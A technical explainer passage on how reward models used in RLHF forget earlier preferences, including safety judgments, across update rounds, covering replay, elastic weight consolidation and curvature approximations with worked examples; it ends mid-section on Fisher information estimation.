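# Forgetting earlier preferences during iterative reward model updates

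## How reward models are updated and what it means to forget a preference

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers fit it to human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the policy, which is the language model that writes the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is appealing because people only have to say which of two answers they prefer, without writing down what makes an answer good.

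Developers usually update a reward model in rounds. In each round, they collect new comparisons, update the reward model and train the policy against it. A round can undo what earlier rounds achieved. For example, a reward model that scores a refusal above a recipe for nerve gas may reverse that ranking after an update on only coding questions, even though no developer or annotator has changed their mind about nerve gas. A value regression occurs when an updated reward model loses a preference or safety judgment that developers still want.

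### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label that says which is better. To get from labels to scores, developers use a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, and arrives at the logistic form:

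$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 from March's reward model may not mean the same as a score of 3 from April's. The margin $m$, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, is therefore the quantity to track. When $m$ falls below zero, the reward model ranks the pair wrongly.

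Fitting the model means choosing parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Its slope has size $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.88 for a pair at −2 and only 0.12 for a pair at 2, so training pushes harder to raise the first pair's margin. Forgetting starts because a pair outside the training set contributes nothing to the gradient, however wrong its margin has become.

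The network is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. Lambert notes that developers mostly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Judgments about poems, code and poisons all use the same parameters, so a change that improves one of them can shift the margins of the others.

### Why updates come in rounds

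Annotators first compare answers from the initial policy, and the reward model is trained on these comparisons. Policy training then moves the policy toward higher scores, and its answers become less like the ones the annotators saw. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the score keeps rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

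Once the policy has changed, more labels on the initial policy's answers are typically not enough to give the reward model its best fit on the current policy's answers. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that best fit human preferences on the initial policy's answers, and $\theta^*$ the parameters that best fit them on the current policy's answers. By definition, the loss on the current answers is at least as high at $\theta^\circ$ as at $\theta^*$, and the two losses are typically equal only before the policy has changed. This assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human judgment everywhere, which seems safe for any real reward model.

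The obvious remedy is to ask people to compare the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues consider that costly and slow, so they instead give more weight to old pairs whose answers the current policy is likely to produce. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model rather than by people. A more accurate reward model probably accounts for only part of the gain. In a single-run comparison, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but a variant that kept the old reward model and only let the policy drift further from its starting point reached 67.5%.

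Anthropic and Meta paid for the new comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic began with 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harm, then added 52,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harm from a stronger system. For about five weeks after that, it updated its reward models and policies roughly weekly and deployed the new policies to its crowdworkers. Each time, the team trained a new reward model on the new and existing comparisons together instead of continuing to train the old one. To test whether the newer answers helped apart from the increase in data, the team trained two policies from equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons. One set came entirely from the earliest models, and the other came in equal parts from all three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred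 the policy from the mixed set.

The weekly phase produced 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness and none on harm. A reward model updated on that phase alone would have had no data to maintain its judgments about harm. Bai and colleagues did not test this, but they report that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness do much worse than chance on the other quality. Keeping the old comparisons in the training mix protected the weekly updates from that outcome.

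Meta followed a similar rhythm a year later. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on a family of open chat models, annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, more than a million in total. Before each new round of policy training, Meta collected comparisons on answers from the latest version, because the accuracy of a reward model "can quickly degrade" on answers of a kind it has not met. Meta, too, retrained its chat reward models on every batch. (The "margin" in Meta's loss is something else: a constant, larger for pairs that annotators rated far apart, which Meta subtracted from the score difference.)

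Forgetting still occurred in the policy. Through the third version, Meta trained each policy only on the answers from the previous version that the reward model scored highest. The third version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhymes. Meta then added top-scoring answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem. The evidence is thin, since Meta noticed the loss by reading outputs and published no figures for the fix. Still, it is clear enough that training only on the newest answers unintentionally weakened a skill the model already had.

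Some developers now choose new pairs by looking for mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a loop that favors pairs similar to those the current reward model gets wrong or scores with low confidence. This uses annotators efficiently, but it also makes the new batch differ from the old data on purpose, and the larger the difference, the riskier it is to train on the new batch alone.

### Four ways to run a new round

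Retraining on all the data is the simplest and safest approach. OpenAI trained every reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) on all the labels it had collected by that point. The computation grows as data accumulates. If every round adds a batch of the same size and training makes one pass, twenty rounds of full retraining process 210 batches, compared with 20 if each batch is used only once. Even so, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners tend to retrain from scratch periodically, partly because continuing to train an existing model on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results.

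A developer can instead continue training the existing reward model on only the new pairs. This needs no stored data and the least computation, but the only protection against forgetting old preferences is any overlap between them and the new pairs.

Replay is a middle option in which the developer keeps some of the earlier pairs and adds their loss to the loss on the new ones. Storage and computation then depend on how many pairs the developer keeps. Van de Ven and colleagues point to evidence that a small number can be enough, since retaining something already learned takes less training than learning it. Choosing which pairs to keep is difficult, because a buffer drawn at random from a million pairs may hold very few about a rare topic such as nerve gas.

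The last option keeps no pairs and adds a penalty on movement:

$$\ell_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \ell_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta^*)$$

The vector $\theta^*$, called the anchor, holds the parameter values from the end of the previous round. The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the penalty for each movement away from the anchor, and elastic weight consolidation is the best-known method for estimating it. Training takes little more computation than training on the new pairs alone, plus the work of estimating $\Sigma$ before the old data are discarded. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the full matrix has about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ entries, so every practical method stores a smaller approximation.

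Saving disk space is seldom a good reason to use a penalty instead of keeping the old data. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons average about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes perhaps five gigabytes of plain text. The penalty's anchor alone takes 140 gigabytes for a reward model of 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Computation and access are more serious reasons. In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) cite the computation required for complete retraining and concerns about data privacy. They also mention developers who adapt someone else's open model to a special domain without permission to use the original training data. Licences can also limit access; *Skywork-Reward-V2* draws on more than 40 public sources, but only where their terms allow it. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, notes that language models' earlier training data are enormous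 and often closed, though he considers instruction datasets small enough for replay. Preference datasets are closer in size to instruction datasets, so replay should be manageable if the developer has the data.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the shape of the loss

When a neural network trains on something new, it tends to quickly lose much of what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers guessed the effect would be mild, because the many small parameter changes that serve a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found drastic forgetting in their experiments, even after small amounts of new training. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the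 forgetting.

Researchers disagree about how far the problem persists in large modern models. Wolfe describes experiments in which reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, tested vision-language models on newer and more varied reasoning tasks and found that standard reinforcement learning still causes catastrophic forgetting. This dispute concerns the policy. Developers fit a reward model to fixed pairs with an ordinary supervised loss, so it doesn't benefit directly from any resistance to forgetting that reinforcement learning may have.

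Whether an old preference survives depends on how far the parameters move and on how much the old loss cares about that movement, which is what curvature measures. Take a reward model with a single parameter $w$. The earlier pairs are best served at $w = 0$, and their loss rises around that point as $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. A large $h$ makes a steep valley, in which a small step is expensive. A small $h$ makes a flat one, in which the parameter can wander at little cost. Let the new pairs pull toward $w = 1$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. Training on both sets together ends at

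$$w = \frac{1}{1+h},$$

which is 0.1 in a steep valley with $h = 9$ and 0.9 in a flat one with $h = 1/9$. The steep valley holds the parameter in place and the flat one lets it go. Training on the new pairs alone ends at 1 in either case, and the old loss rises by 4.5 in the steep valley and by 0.06 in the flat one.

A developer who has discarded the old pairs but recorded $h$ can add the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ and get exactly the same parameter value as joint training. This is the argument for storing curvature instead of data, but it depends on the recorded value being right. With a resistance of 1 in both valleys, the parameter stops at 0.5 in each. In the steep valley, the old loss is then 25 times higher than after joint training. In the flat valley, the model loses half of what the new pairs could have taught it, for almost no benefit.

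With many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, and each direction of movement has its own steepness. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, define forgetting as the rise in the old loss and approximate it, for a movement $\Delta w$ away from a fitted solution, by

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} H\, \Delta w \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max} \lVert \Delta w \rVert^2,$$

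where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. They tested the idea on small networks that classified handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. When they trained both tasks with settings that favor wide valleys, such as dropout and a decaying learning rate, forgetting averaged 1.6; with neither, it averaged 19.4. Applying the settings to the first task only gave 4.8, and to the second only, 12.5. The valley that the old task leaves behind mattered most.

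The approximation holds only near the old solution. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the bound is uninformative once the parameters have moved far, although curvature and forgetting were still correlated at that distance in its experiments. *PLATE* (2026) adds that the curvature of the old loss is generally intractable to compute and hard to estimate reliably without the old data, so a developer has to estimate it before deleting that data.

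The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and drops to 0.018 at a margin of 4. The loss is therefore flattest around the preferences that the reward model has learned most firmly. Suppose an update moves such a pair's margin from 4 to −1, so that the model now ranks the pair wrongly. A second-order estimate made at the old margin puts the new loss at 0.33, but the actual loss is 1.31. The estimate can thus make changes to a clear-cut safety judgment look nearly harmless until the reward model gets that judgment wrong.

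### A table of versions and batches

Measuring forgetting takes a held-out test set for every batch. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arrange the results in a table $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on batch $j$ of the model version that has just finished training on batch $i$. For a reward model, accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Zhang and colleagues supply a small example. They trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts about relationships, and then continued on posts about other topics, without the earlier pairs and without a penalty:

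| Reward model version | Batch 1: relationships | Batch 2: other topics |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 74.4% | not reported |
| After round 2 | 69.7% | 75.0% |

Forgetting shows up down a column. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato condense the columns into one figure, the backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on each earlier batch with the accuracy right after the model trained on it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left( R_{T,i} - R_{i,i} \right)$$

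With two batches, the sum has one term, 69.7 − 74.4, or −4.7 percentage points. On a test set of 45,148 pairs, that is a net loss of about 2,100 correct rankings, since some pairs may have gone from wrong to right while a larger number went from right to wrong. Averaging over batches hides losses in the same way, because gains of three points on each of two batches offset a six-point loss on a safety batch.

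Forgetting is measured by comparing successive versions of a reward model on the same test set, not by comparing one version's scores across test sets. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on data from all three phases of collection, scored 74%, 70% and 67% on the test sets from those phases. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the improving quality of the answers, since good answers are harder to tell apart. Small drops between versions can also be misleading. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, and at an accuracy near 65% a test set of that size has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a drop of a point or two on a single batch may be chance.

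### Forgetting, new guidelines and new wishes

Developers sometimes change their guidelines on purpose, which can make old preference labels wrong, so a drop in accuracy on those labels does not prove that a reward model has forgotten something. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI moved from flat refusals to answers that help as far as safety permits. An old pair that ranks a curt refusal above a careful partial answer now carries the wrong label. A reward model that reverses this ranking is doing what its developers want, but its backward transfer still goes down. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), recommends its rule-based scores partly because developers can update them easily when the desired behavior changes.

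People also change what they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when official policy and public opinion both shifted between stages. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) builds such change into the Bradley-Terry model by letting the reward depend on time. The loss at the present time $T$ weights a comparison from time $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a comparison counts for about a third as much as one made ten steps later. The method beat standard preference training when preferences drifted, though the researchers simulated some of that drift by switching the reward models that supplied the labels.

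Annotators' judgments can drift while what users want stays the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this drift separately from the shift caused by a changing policy, and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits. To check for drift, OpenAI's summarization team included comparisons between its supervised baseline and the human-written reference summaries in most batches, and tracked how often annotators chose one over the other. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

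To distinguish forgetting from a change in preferences, evaluators can have current annotators relabel the old pairs under current guidelines, without seeing the original labels. If the annotators confirm the old label and the new reward model ranks the pair wrongly, the model has forgotten the preference. If they reverse the label, it is outdated and the pair should be removed from the test set. A comparison's age isn't enough to tell whether its label is outdated. A discount like that of Son and colleagues, which depends on the date of a comparison, reduces the weight of five-year-old judgments about nerve gas and face masks equally, though the judgment about face masks is more likely to have changed.

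## Elastic weight consolidation and the running sum of curvature

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a way to choose the matrix $\Sigma$ in the penalty on movement. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and compared the penalty to a set of springs. Each spring ties one parameter to its old value, and it is stiffer if the parameter mattered more for the old task. For a reward model, each round counts as a task. The method works only if there is a good solution for the new data near the old solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think this is likely in large networks, where many parameter settings perform equally well.

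### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as statistical inference, in which every setting of the parameters has a probability in light of the data. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the earlier preference pairs and $\mathcal{D}_2$ the new ones. If the two batches are independent given the parameters $\theta$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_2 \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_1) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_2 \mid \mathcal{D}_1).$$

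The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new pairs. The last term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it. The middle term is the posterior from the first round, which serves as the prior for the second. The old pairs affect training only through this term, so a developer who could store this distribution exactly could delete them without changing the result.

For a neural network, that is out of reach. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution with a Gaussian. The first round ended at $\theta_1^*$, a minimum of $-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_1)$. The slope there is zero, so a second-order expansion around that point has no linear term:

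$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_1^*)^{\top} H_1\, (\theta - \theta_1^*) + \text{constant}$$

Here $H_1$ is the Hessian at $\theta_1^*$. The distribution is Gaussian because its logarithm is quadratic. It is centred on the old solution and is narrow in the directions where the old loss rises steeply.

The Hessian still takes too much computation, so EWC substitutes the Fisher information $F$, the expected outer product of the gradient of the log-likelihood with itself. Computing $F$ requires only first derivatives, its curvature is never negative in any direction, and near a minimum it approximates the second derivative of the loss. In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) writes the substitution as $H_1 \approx N_1 F$, where $N_1$ is the number of old examples. He notes that this approximation assumes near-perfect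 predictions on the old data. Reward models don't make such predictions, and how much this matters depends on how a developer estimates $F$.

Finally, EWC makes the diagonal approximation, keeping one value $F_i$ for each parameter. The loss for the new round is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{1,i}^*)^2.$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the old data relative to the new. If there are $N_1$ old pairs and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is an average over $N_2$ new pairs, the derivation implies $\lambda = N_1/N_2$, which is 20 for 100,000 old pairs and 5,000 new ones. In practice, researchers tune $\lambda$.

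### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffle of the pixels for each task. Ordinary training on a second shuffle ruined performance on the first. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally preserved much of the performance on the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task while still performing well on the first.

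The team then trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, with returns to earlier games. Each game added at most 1 point to the total score, awarded for human-level play. The total stayed below 1 without the penalty. Agents trained with the penalty learned several games, though they fell short of ten separately trained networks. The agents also had a replay buffer for each game and a few game-specific parameters, so this result wasn't due to EWC alone.

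The most useful experiment for judging the method tested the Fisher information itself. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the parameters of an agent trained on one game. Noise scaled to be small where the diagonal Fisher values were large did less harm than uniform noise, so the values do carry information about which parameters matter. But noise confined to directions that the Fisher information marked as irrelevant did as much damage as the scaled noise, when it should have done none. The researchers concluded that their estimate was overconfident that some parameters were unimportant. In a reward model, a parameter with a recorded curvature of zero can move any distance without a penalty, even if the margins of old safety pairs depend on it.

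### One anchor or several

In a third round, a developer has to decide where to anchor the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested staying close to the solutions of both earlier tasks, either with two separate penalties or with a single quadratic penalty equal to their sum. Huszár objected that this counts the first task twice.

An example with one parameter shows why. Suppose that three rounds have losses of curvature 1, with minima at 0, 1 and 2. Joint training on all three ends at 1. If the developer trains in sequence, round 2 ends at 0.5, the same place as joint training on the first two rounds. In round 3, separate penalties anchored at 0 and 0.5 bring the parameter to 0.83 instead of 1. The anchor at 0.5 already reflects round 1, so adding another penalty at 0 gives round 1 a weight of one half in the final result, compared with one sixth for round 2 and one third for round 3.

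Huszár applied the Laplace approximation again after each task, to everything learned so far. This leaves a single anchor at the latest solution, and the curvatures add up:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \Big( \sum_{t<T} \lambda_t F_{t,i} \Big) (\theta_i - \theta_{T-1,i}^*)^2$$

The inner sum is the accumulated curvature. In the example, the accumulated curvature is 2 and the anchor is 0.5, so round 3 ends at 1, the same result as joint training. The developer stores one anchor and one running sum, regardless of the number of rounds.

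Kirkpatrick's team replied in 2018 with a letter whose title calls the original penalty "empirically valid". Later experiments suggest that the choice between separate penalties and a running sum matters less than the argument might imply. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) trained a deliberately small network on five shuffles of the digits, and it retained the first task better with separate penalties, in line with Huszár's analysis. When they trained on 50 alphabets in sequence, they found no significant difference in how well the first alphabet was retained. Average accuracy over all 50 was 67.3% with separate penalties and 70.0% with a running sum, and both figures varied by several points with the order of the alphabets. Huszár predicted that tuning $\lambda$ for each task could hide the bias.

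Storage is a clearer reason to prefer the running sum. For the alphabets, a network of 217,000 parameters required 11.1 million stored values in total with separate penalties, compared with 446,000 with the running sum. A developer might still want extra weight on round 1 if it contained the safety data, but it would be better to raise $\lambda_t$ for that batch directly than to rely on it happening to come first.

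### Forgetting on purpose

Schwarz and colleagues added a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 to the running sum:

$$F_t^{\text{sum}} = \gamma\, F_{t-1}^{\text{sum}} + F_t$$

They also multiply the sum by $\gamma$ when they use it in the penalty, so the curvature from $k$ rounds ago has a weight of $\gamma^k$. They do this because a network of fixed size must forget some old information to learn something new, and they consider gradual forgetting better than sudden forgetting. When they retrained their networks on earlier tasks, a lower $\gamma$ could improve overall performance.

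This decay is a risky default for reward models. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value used for the alphabets, a batch from 52 rounds ago keeps 7% of its weight. If the developer updates weekly, safety comparisons from a year ago have almost no protection left unless newer batches cover the same judgments. The decay also has the same weakness as discounting comparisons by date.

Huszár describes an alternative that lets a developer remove a particular batch. It keeps one penalty per task but corrects the centres so that no task counts twice. In the example with three rounds, the corrected centre for round 2 is 1, the minimum of that round's own loss, instead of 0.5. When annotators relabel a batch under new guidelines, the developer can drop the old batch's penalty and train on the relabelled pairs as new data. However, storage again grows with every round.

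Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's Fisher information to the same overall size, because otherwise its magnitude depends on how deterministic the network's outputs are. This departs from the derivation, which weights each batch by its number of examples. The rescaling probably helps a reward model, since a safety batch of 2,000 pairs then gets as much protection as a helpfulness batch of 50,000.

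### What the diagonal approximation discards

A diagonal matrix records how much the old loss rises when each parameter moves alone. It has no record of what happens when they move together. Suppose the margins of the old pairs depend on the sum of two parameters, and the old loss rises with the square of any change in that sum. For movements $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the true rise and the diagonal estimate are

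$$\tfrac{1}{2}k(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}k(\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2).$$

If both parameters go up by 1, the old loss rises by $2k$, but the diagonal estimate is only $k$, and this underestimate leads to forgetting. If one goes up by 1 and the other down by 1, their sum is unchanged and the old loss doesn't rise, but the estimate is still $k$, which needlessly blocks new learning.

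The errors grow with the number of parameters involved. If 1,000 parameters contribute to the sum and all move by the same amount, the diagonal estimate is 1,000 times too small. Raising $\lambda$ by a factor of 1,000 would correct the estimate, but it would also multiply the penalty on every harmless movement by 1,000, so no single value of $\lambda$ corrects both errors.

### Keeping the interactions within a layer

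Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, keep an approximation of how the parameters within each layer interact, and discard only the interactions between layers. A layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. For a single example, the layer's block of the Hessian is exactly a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices:

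$$H_{\text{layer}} = Q \otimes G, \qquad Q = a a^{\top}$$

$Q$ describes the layer's inputs, and $G$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity. The Kronecker product multiplies every entry of $Q$ by the whole of $G$. Over a dataset, the method averages $Q$ and $G$ separately, which is exact only if the two are unrelated. The penalty for changing the weights by $\Delta W$ is then

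$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}\!\left( \Delta W^{\top} G\, \Delta W\, Q \right).$$

The penalty is large when a change alters the layer's response to inputs that were common in the old data, in output directions that the old loss is sensitive to. Many individual weights can move a long way without penalty if those responses stay the same.

The two Kronecker factors take much less storage than the full block of the Hessian. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The factors have 33.6 million in total, twice as many as the diagonal. However, the sum of two Kronecker products generally isn't a Kronecker product, so to keep a running sum, a developer must either store the factors from every round or make a further approximation to merge them.

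Ritter and colleagues tested the method on 50 shuffles of the digits in sequence. To limit capacity, they used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, smaller than those in earlier work. The Kronecker-factored version kept average test accuracy above 90% across all 50 tasks, almost as high as a network trained jointly on all the data. The diagonal methods did substantially worse.

Changing $\lambda$ had the effect that the two-parameter example suggests. At $\lambda = 1$, the value the theory implies, both versions learned the latest task well and gradually forgot the first, though the Kronecker-factored version forgot it more slowly. At $\lambda = 3$, the Kronecker-factored version did about equally well on the first and latest tasks. The researchers found no value of $\lambda$ that achieved this for the diagonal version. At $\lambda = 100$, both versions retained the first task but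 could no longer learn new ones well.

They also trained a convolutional network on five image datasets in turn: handwritten digits, letters, clothing, house numbers and photographs of objects. The table shows the network's average accuracy across all five after training on the last one.

| Method | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalty for each dataset | 82.96% | 85.32% |
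| One anchor and a running sum | 82.71% | 85.40% |
| One anchor, all curvature recomputed there | 82.55% | 85.35% |

The choice of matrix changed accuracy by about 2.5 points, while the number of anchors made almost no difference. With a running sum, most of the gain came on the last two datasets. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.1% on the photographs, but only from 96.5% to 97.2% on the handwritten digits, which came first. Here the diagonal approximation did more harm by hindering new learning than by causing forgetting.

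One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper was surprised that a running sum beat separate penalties on the shuffled digits, and considered that question still open. Another disliked how sensitive the results were to $\lambda$. This sensitivity is a practical problem for reward models. Ritter and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for the best validation error across all tasks at the end of training, which requires held-out data from every earlier task. A developer who deletes the old pairs should at least keep a test set from each round, or they can only guess at $\lambda$.

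### Storing only the steepest directions

Another way to compress the full matrix is to keep its $k$ steepest directions and discard the rest. If the old loss is quadratic, the resulting error has a simple bound. For a movement $\Delta\theta$, the penalty understates the rise in the old loss by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{k+1} \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2,$$

where $h_{k+1}$ is the curvature of the steepest direction that the developer discarded. A few stored directions are enough if the curvature falls off quickly, and Ritter and colleagues cite evidence that the loss of a neural network is flat in most directions.

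That may not help much with rare judgments. Curvature adds up over pairs, so a direction that matters only to 1,000 pairs about nerve gas will usually have far less total curvature than one that matters to a million pairs about writing style. A developer who keeps only the highest-curvature directions could discard all protection for the nerve gas pairs and still have a small error on the total loss. Computing these directions separately for the safety data would avoid this.

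Formal results on the error of such penalties are easiest to prove in linear regression, where the loss is quadratic and its curvature is the same everywhere. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) proves lower bounds in that setting for two simple methods, including a ridge penalty that penalizes movement equally in all directions. In a neural network, the loss isn't quadratic and its curvature changes with the parameters, which adds two errors that even a full curvature matrix would not remove.

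### Old measurements and a loss that is not quadratic

The running sum adds curvature matrices measured at different solutions. The developer measures the round 1 matrix at the round 1 solution, but in round 5 the penalty applies it around the round 4 solution. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that one should recompute every matrix at the latest solution, but call this an infeasible burden. Recomputing the matrices would also require the old data.

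For a reward model, the stale values can be far off. Suppose a safety pair had a margin of 4 at the end of round 1. The curvature of its loss with respect to the margin was then 0.018, and this value was added to the sum. If round 2 lowers the margin to 1, the true curvature rises to 0.197, 11 times as high. The pair is now much closer to being ranked wrongly, but it gets no more protection in round 3 because the sum still uses the old value.

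Fresh measurements would not remove the error from large movements, such as the earlier example of a margin that fell from 4 to −1. The quadratic penalty is also symmetric, so a pair adds as much to it when its margin rises by 3 as when it falls by 3, even though a higher margin lowers the old loss. The penalty can therefore discourage updates that would improve the reward model's old judgments.

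*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It shows that the usual form of EWC is a first-order approximation to a requirement that the loss on each old example stay the same. An example with a small loss gradient, such as a firmly learned safety preference, therefore contributes little to the penalty, though later training can still make the model forget it.

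These errors had very little effect in the experiments of Ritter and colleagues. When they recomputed all the curvature at the latest solution, using the old data, accuracy barely changed on either the shuffled digits or the five image datasets. On the digits, the Kronecker-factored method also came close to joint training, so errors of any kind could have lowered accuracy only slightly. But the networks were small, the labels were clear, and the researchers had tuned $\lambda$ to keep old accuracy high. The errors could do more harm in a reward model whose margins shift a great deal between rounds.

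### Less room with every round

Without decay, the accumulated curvature never shrinks, which can cause the opposite failure: a model that remembers everything and learns nothing. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) calls this cost intransigence. If the new loss pulls on a parameter with slope $g$ and the accumulated curvature is $C$, the parameter stops after moving

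$$\Delta = \frac{g}{\lambda C}.$$

If every round adds the same curvature, the same pull moves the parameter one twentieth as far after 20 rounds as after one.

Slower parameter movement can be appropriate, since joint training on 21 batches would also keep the newest one from dominating. Slower movement is a mistake when the curvature matrix penalizes harmless parameter changes, as the diagonal approximation does, or when a solution that suits all the batches lies far from the anchor. Joint training could find that solution, but the penalty keeps the model away from it.

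In *NORACL*, Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) analyze a stream of tasks simple enough to treat mathematically and show that a network's effective plasticity under EWC, its remaining ability to learn, falls steadily as tasks accumulate. The problem is worst when the tasks have little in common, because each one then makes a different set of parameters important, until few are free to change.

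The experimental evidence that accumulation is the cause is weaker. Schwarz and colleagues trained a network on several Atari games in sequence and compared its score on the newest game with that of a network trained on that game alone. With EWC, the score was 55% of the single-game result after one earlier game and 54% after five. Training without a penalty reached 117% and 98%. They take this as a sign that accumulated penalties constrain the network too much, but nearly all of the drop in score had appeared after one earlier game. The strength of the penalty, or its diagonal form, seems a better explanation than the number of penalties.

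Decay limits the build-up. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the accumulated curvature can never exceed that of 19 average rounds, but old protection is lost, as described above. *NORACL* adds neurons instead. It enlarges a layer when the layer's neurons are all producing independent features and most of its parameters have high Fisher values. The new neurons carry no penalty, and their outgoing weights start at zero, so the network's outputs don't change at first. Raghunathan and colleagues report accuracy equal to or better than that of fixed networks sized in advance for the whole sequence, with 10–20% fewer parameters.

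A reward model built on a large language model has far more parameters than any of these networks, and its rounds are more alike than a set of Atari games. Rigidity should therefore take longer to appear, but developers who only look for forgetting could easily miss it, because a reward model that has stopped learning has a backward transfer of about zero, which looks like perfect retention. The warning sign is that accuracy on each new batch, measured immediately after the model has trained on it, falls from round to round.

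## How the Fisher information is estimated and what each shortcut costs

The original paper on elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gave little detail on how to compute the Fisher values and came with no official code, as van de Ven (2025) points out in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. Programmers have computed them in different ways, and researchers who use EWC rarely report which method they chose. Van de Ven compared five of these methods.

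### Five versions of one quantity

The definition contains two averages. For a single parameter $\theta_i$, it is

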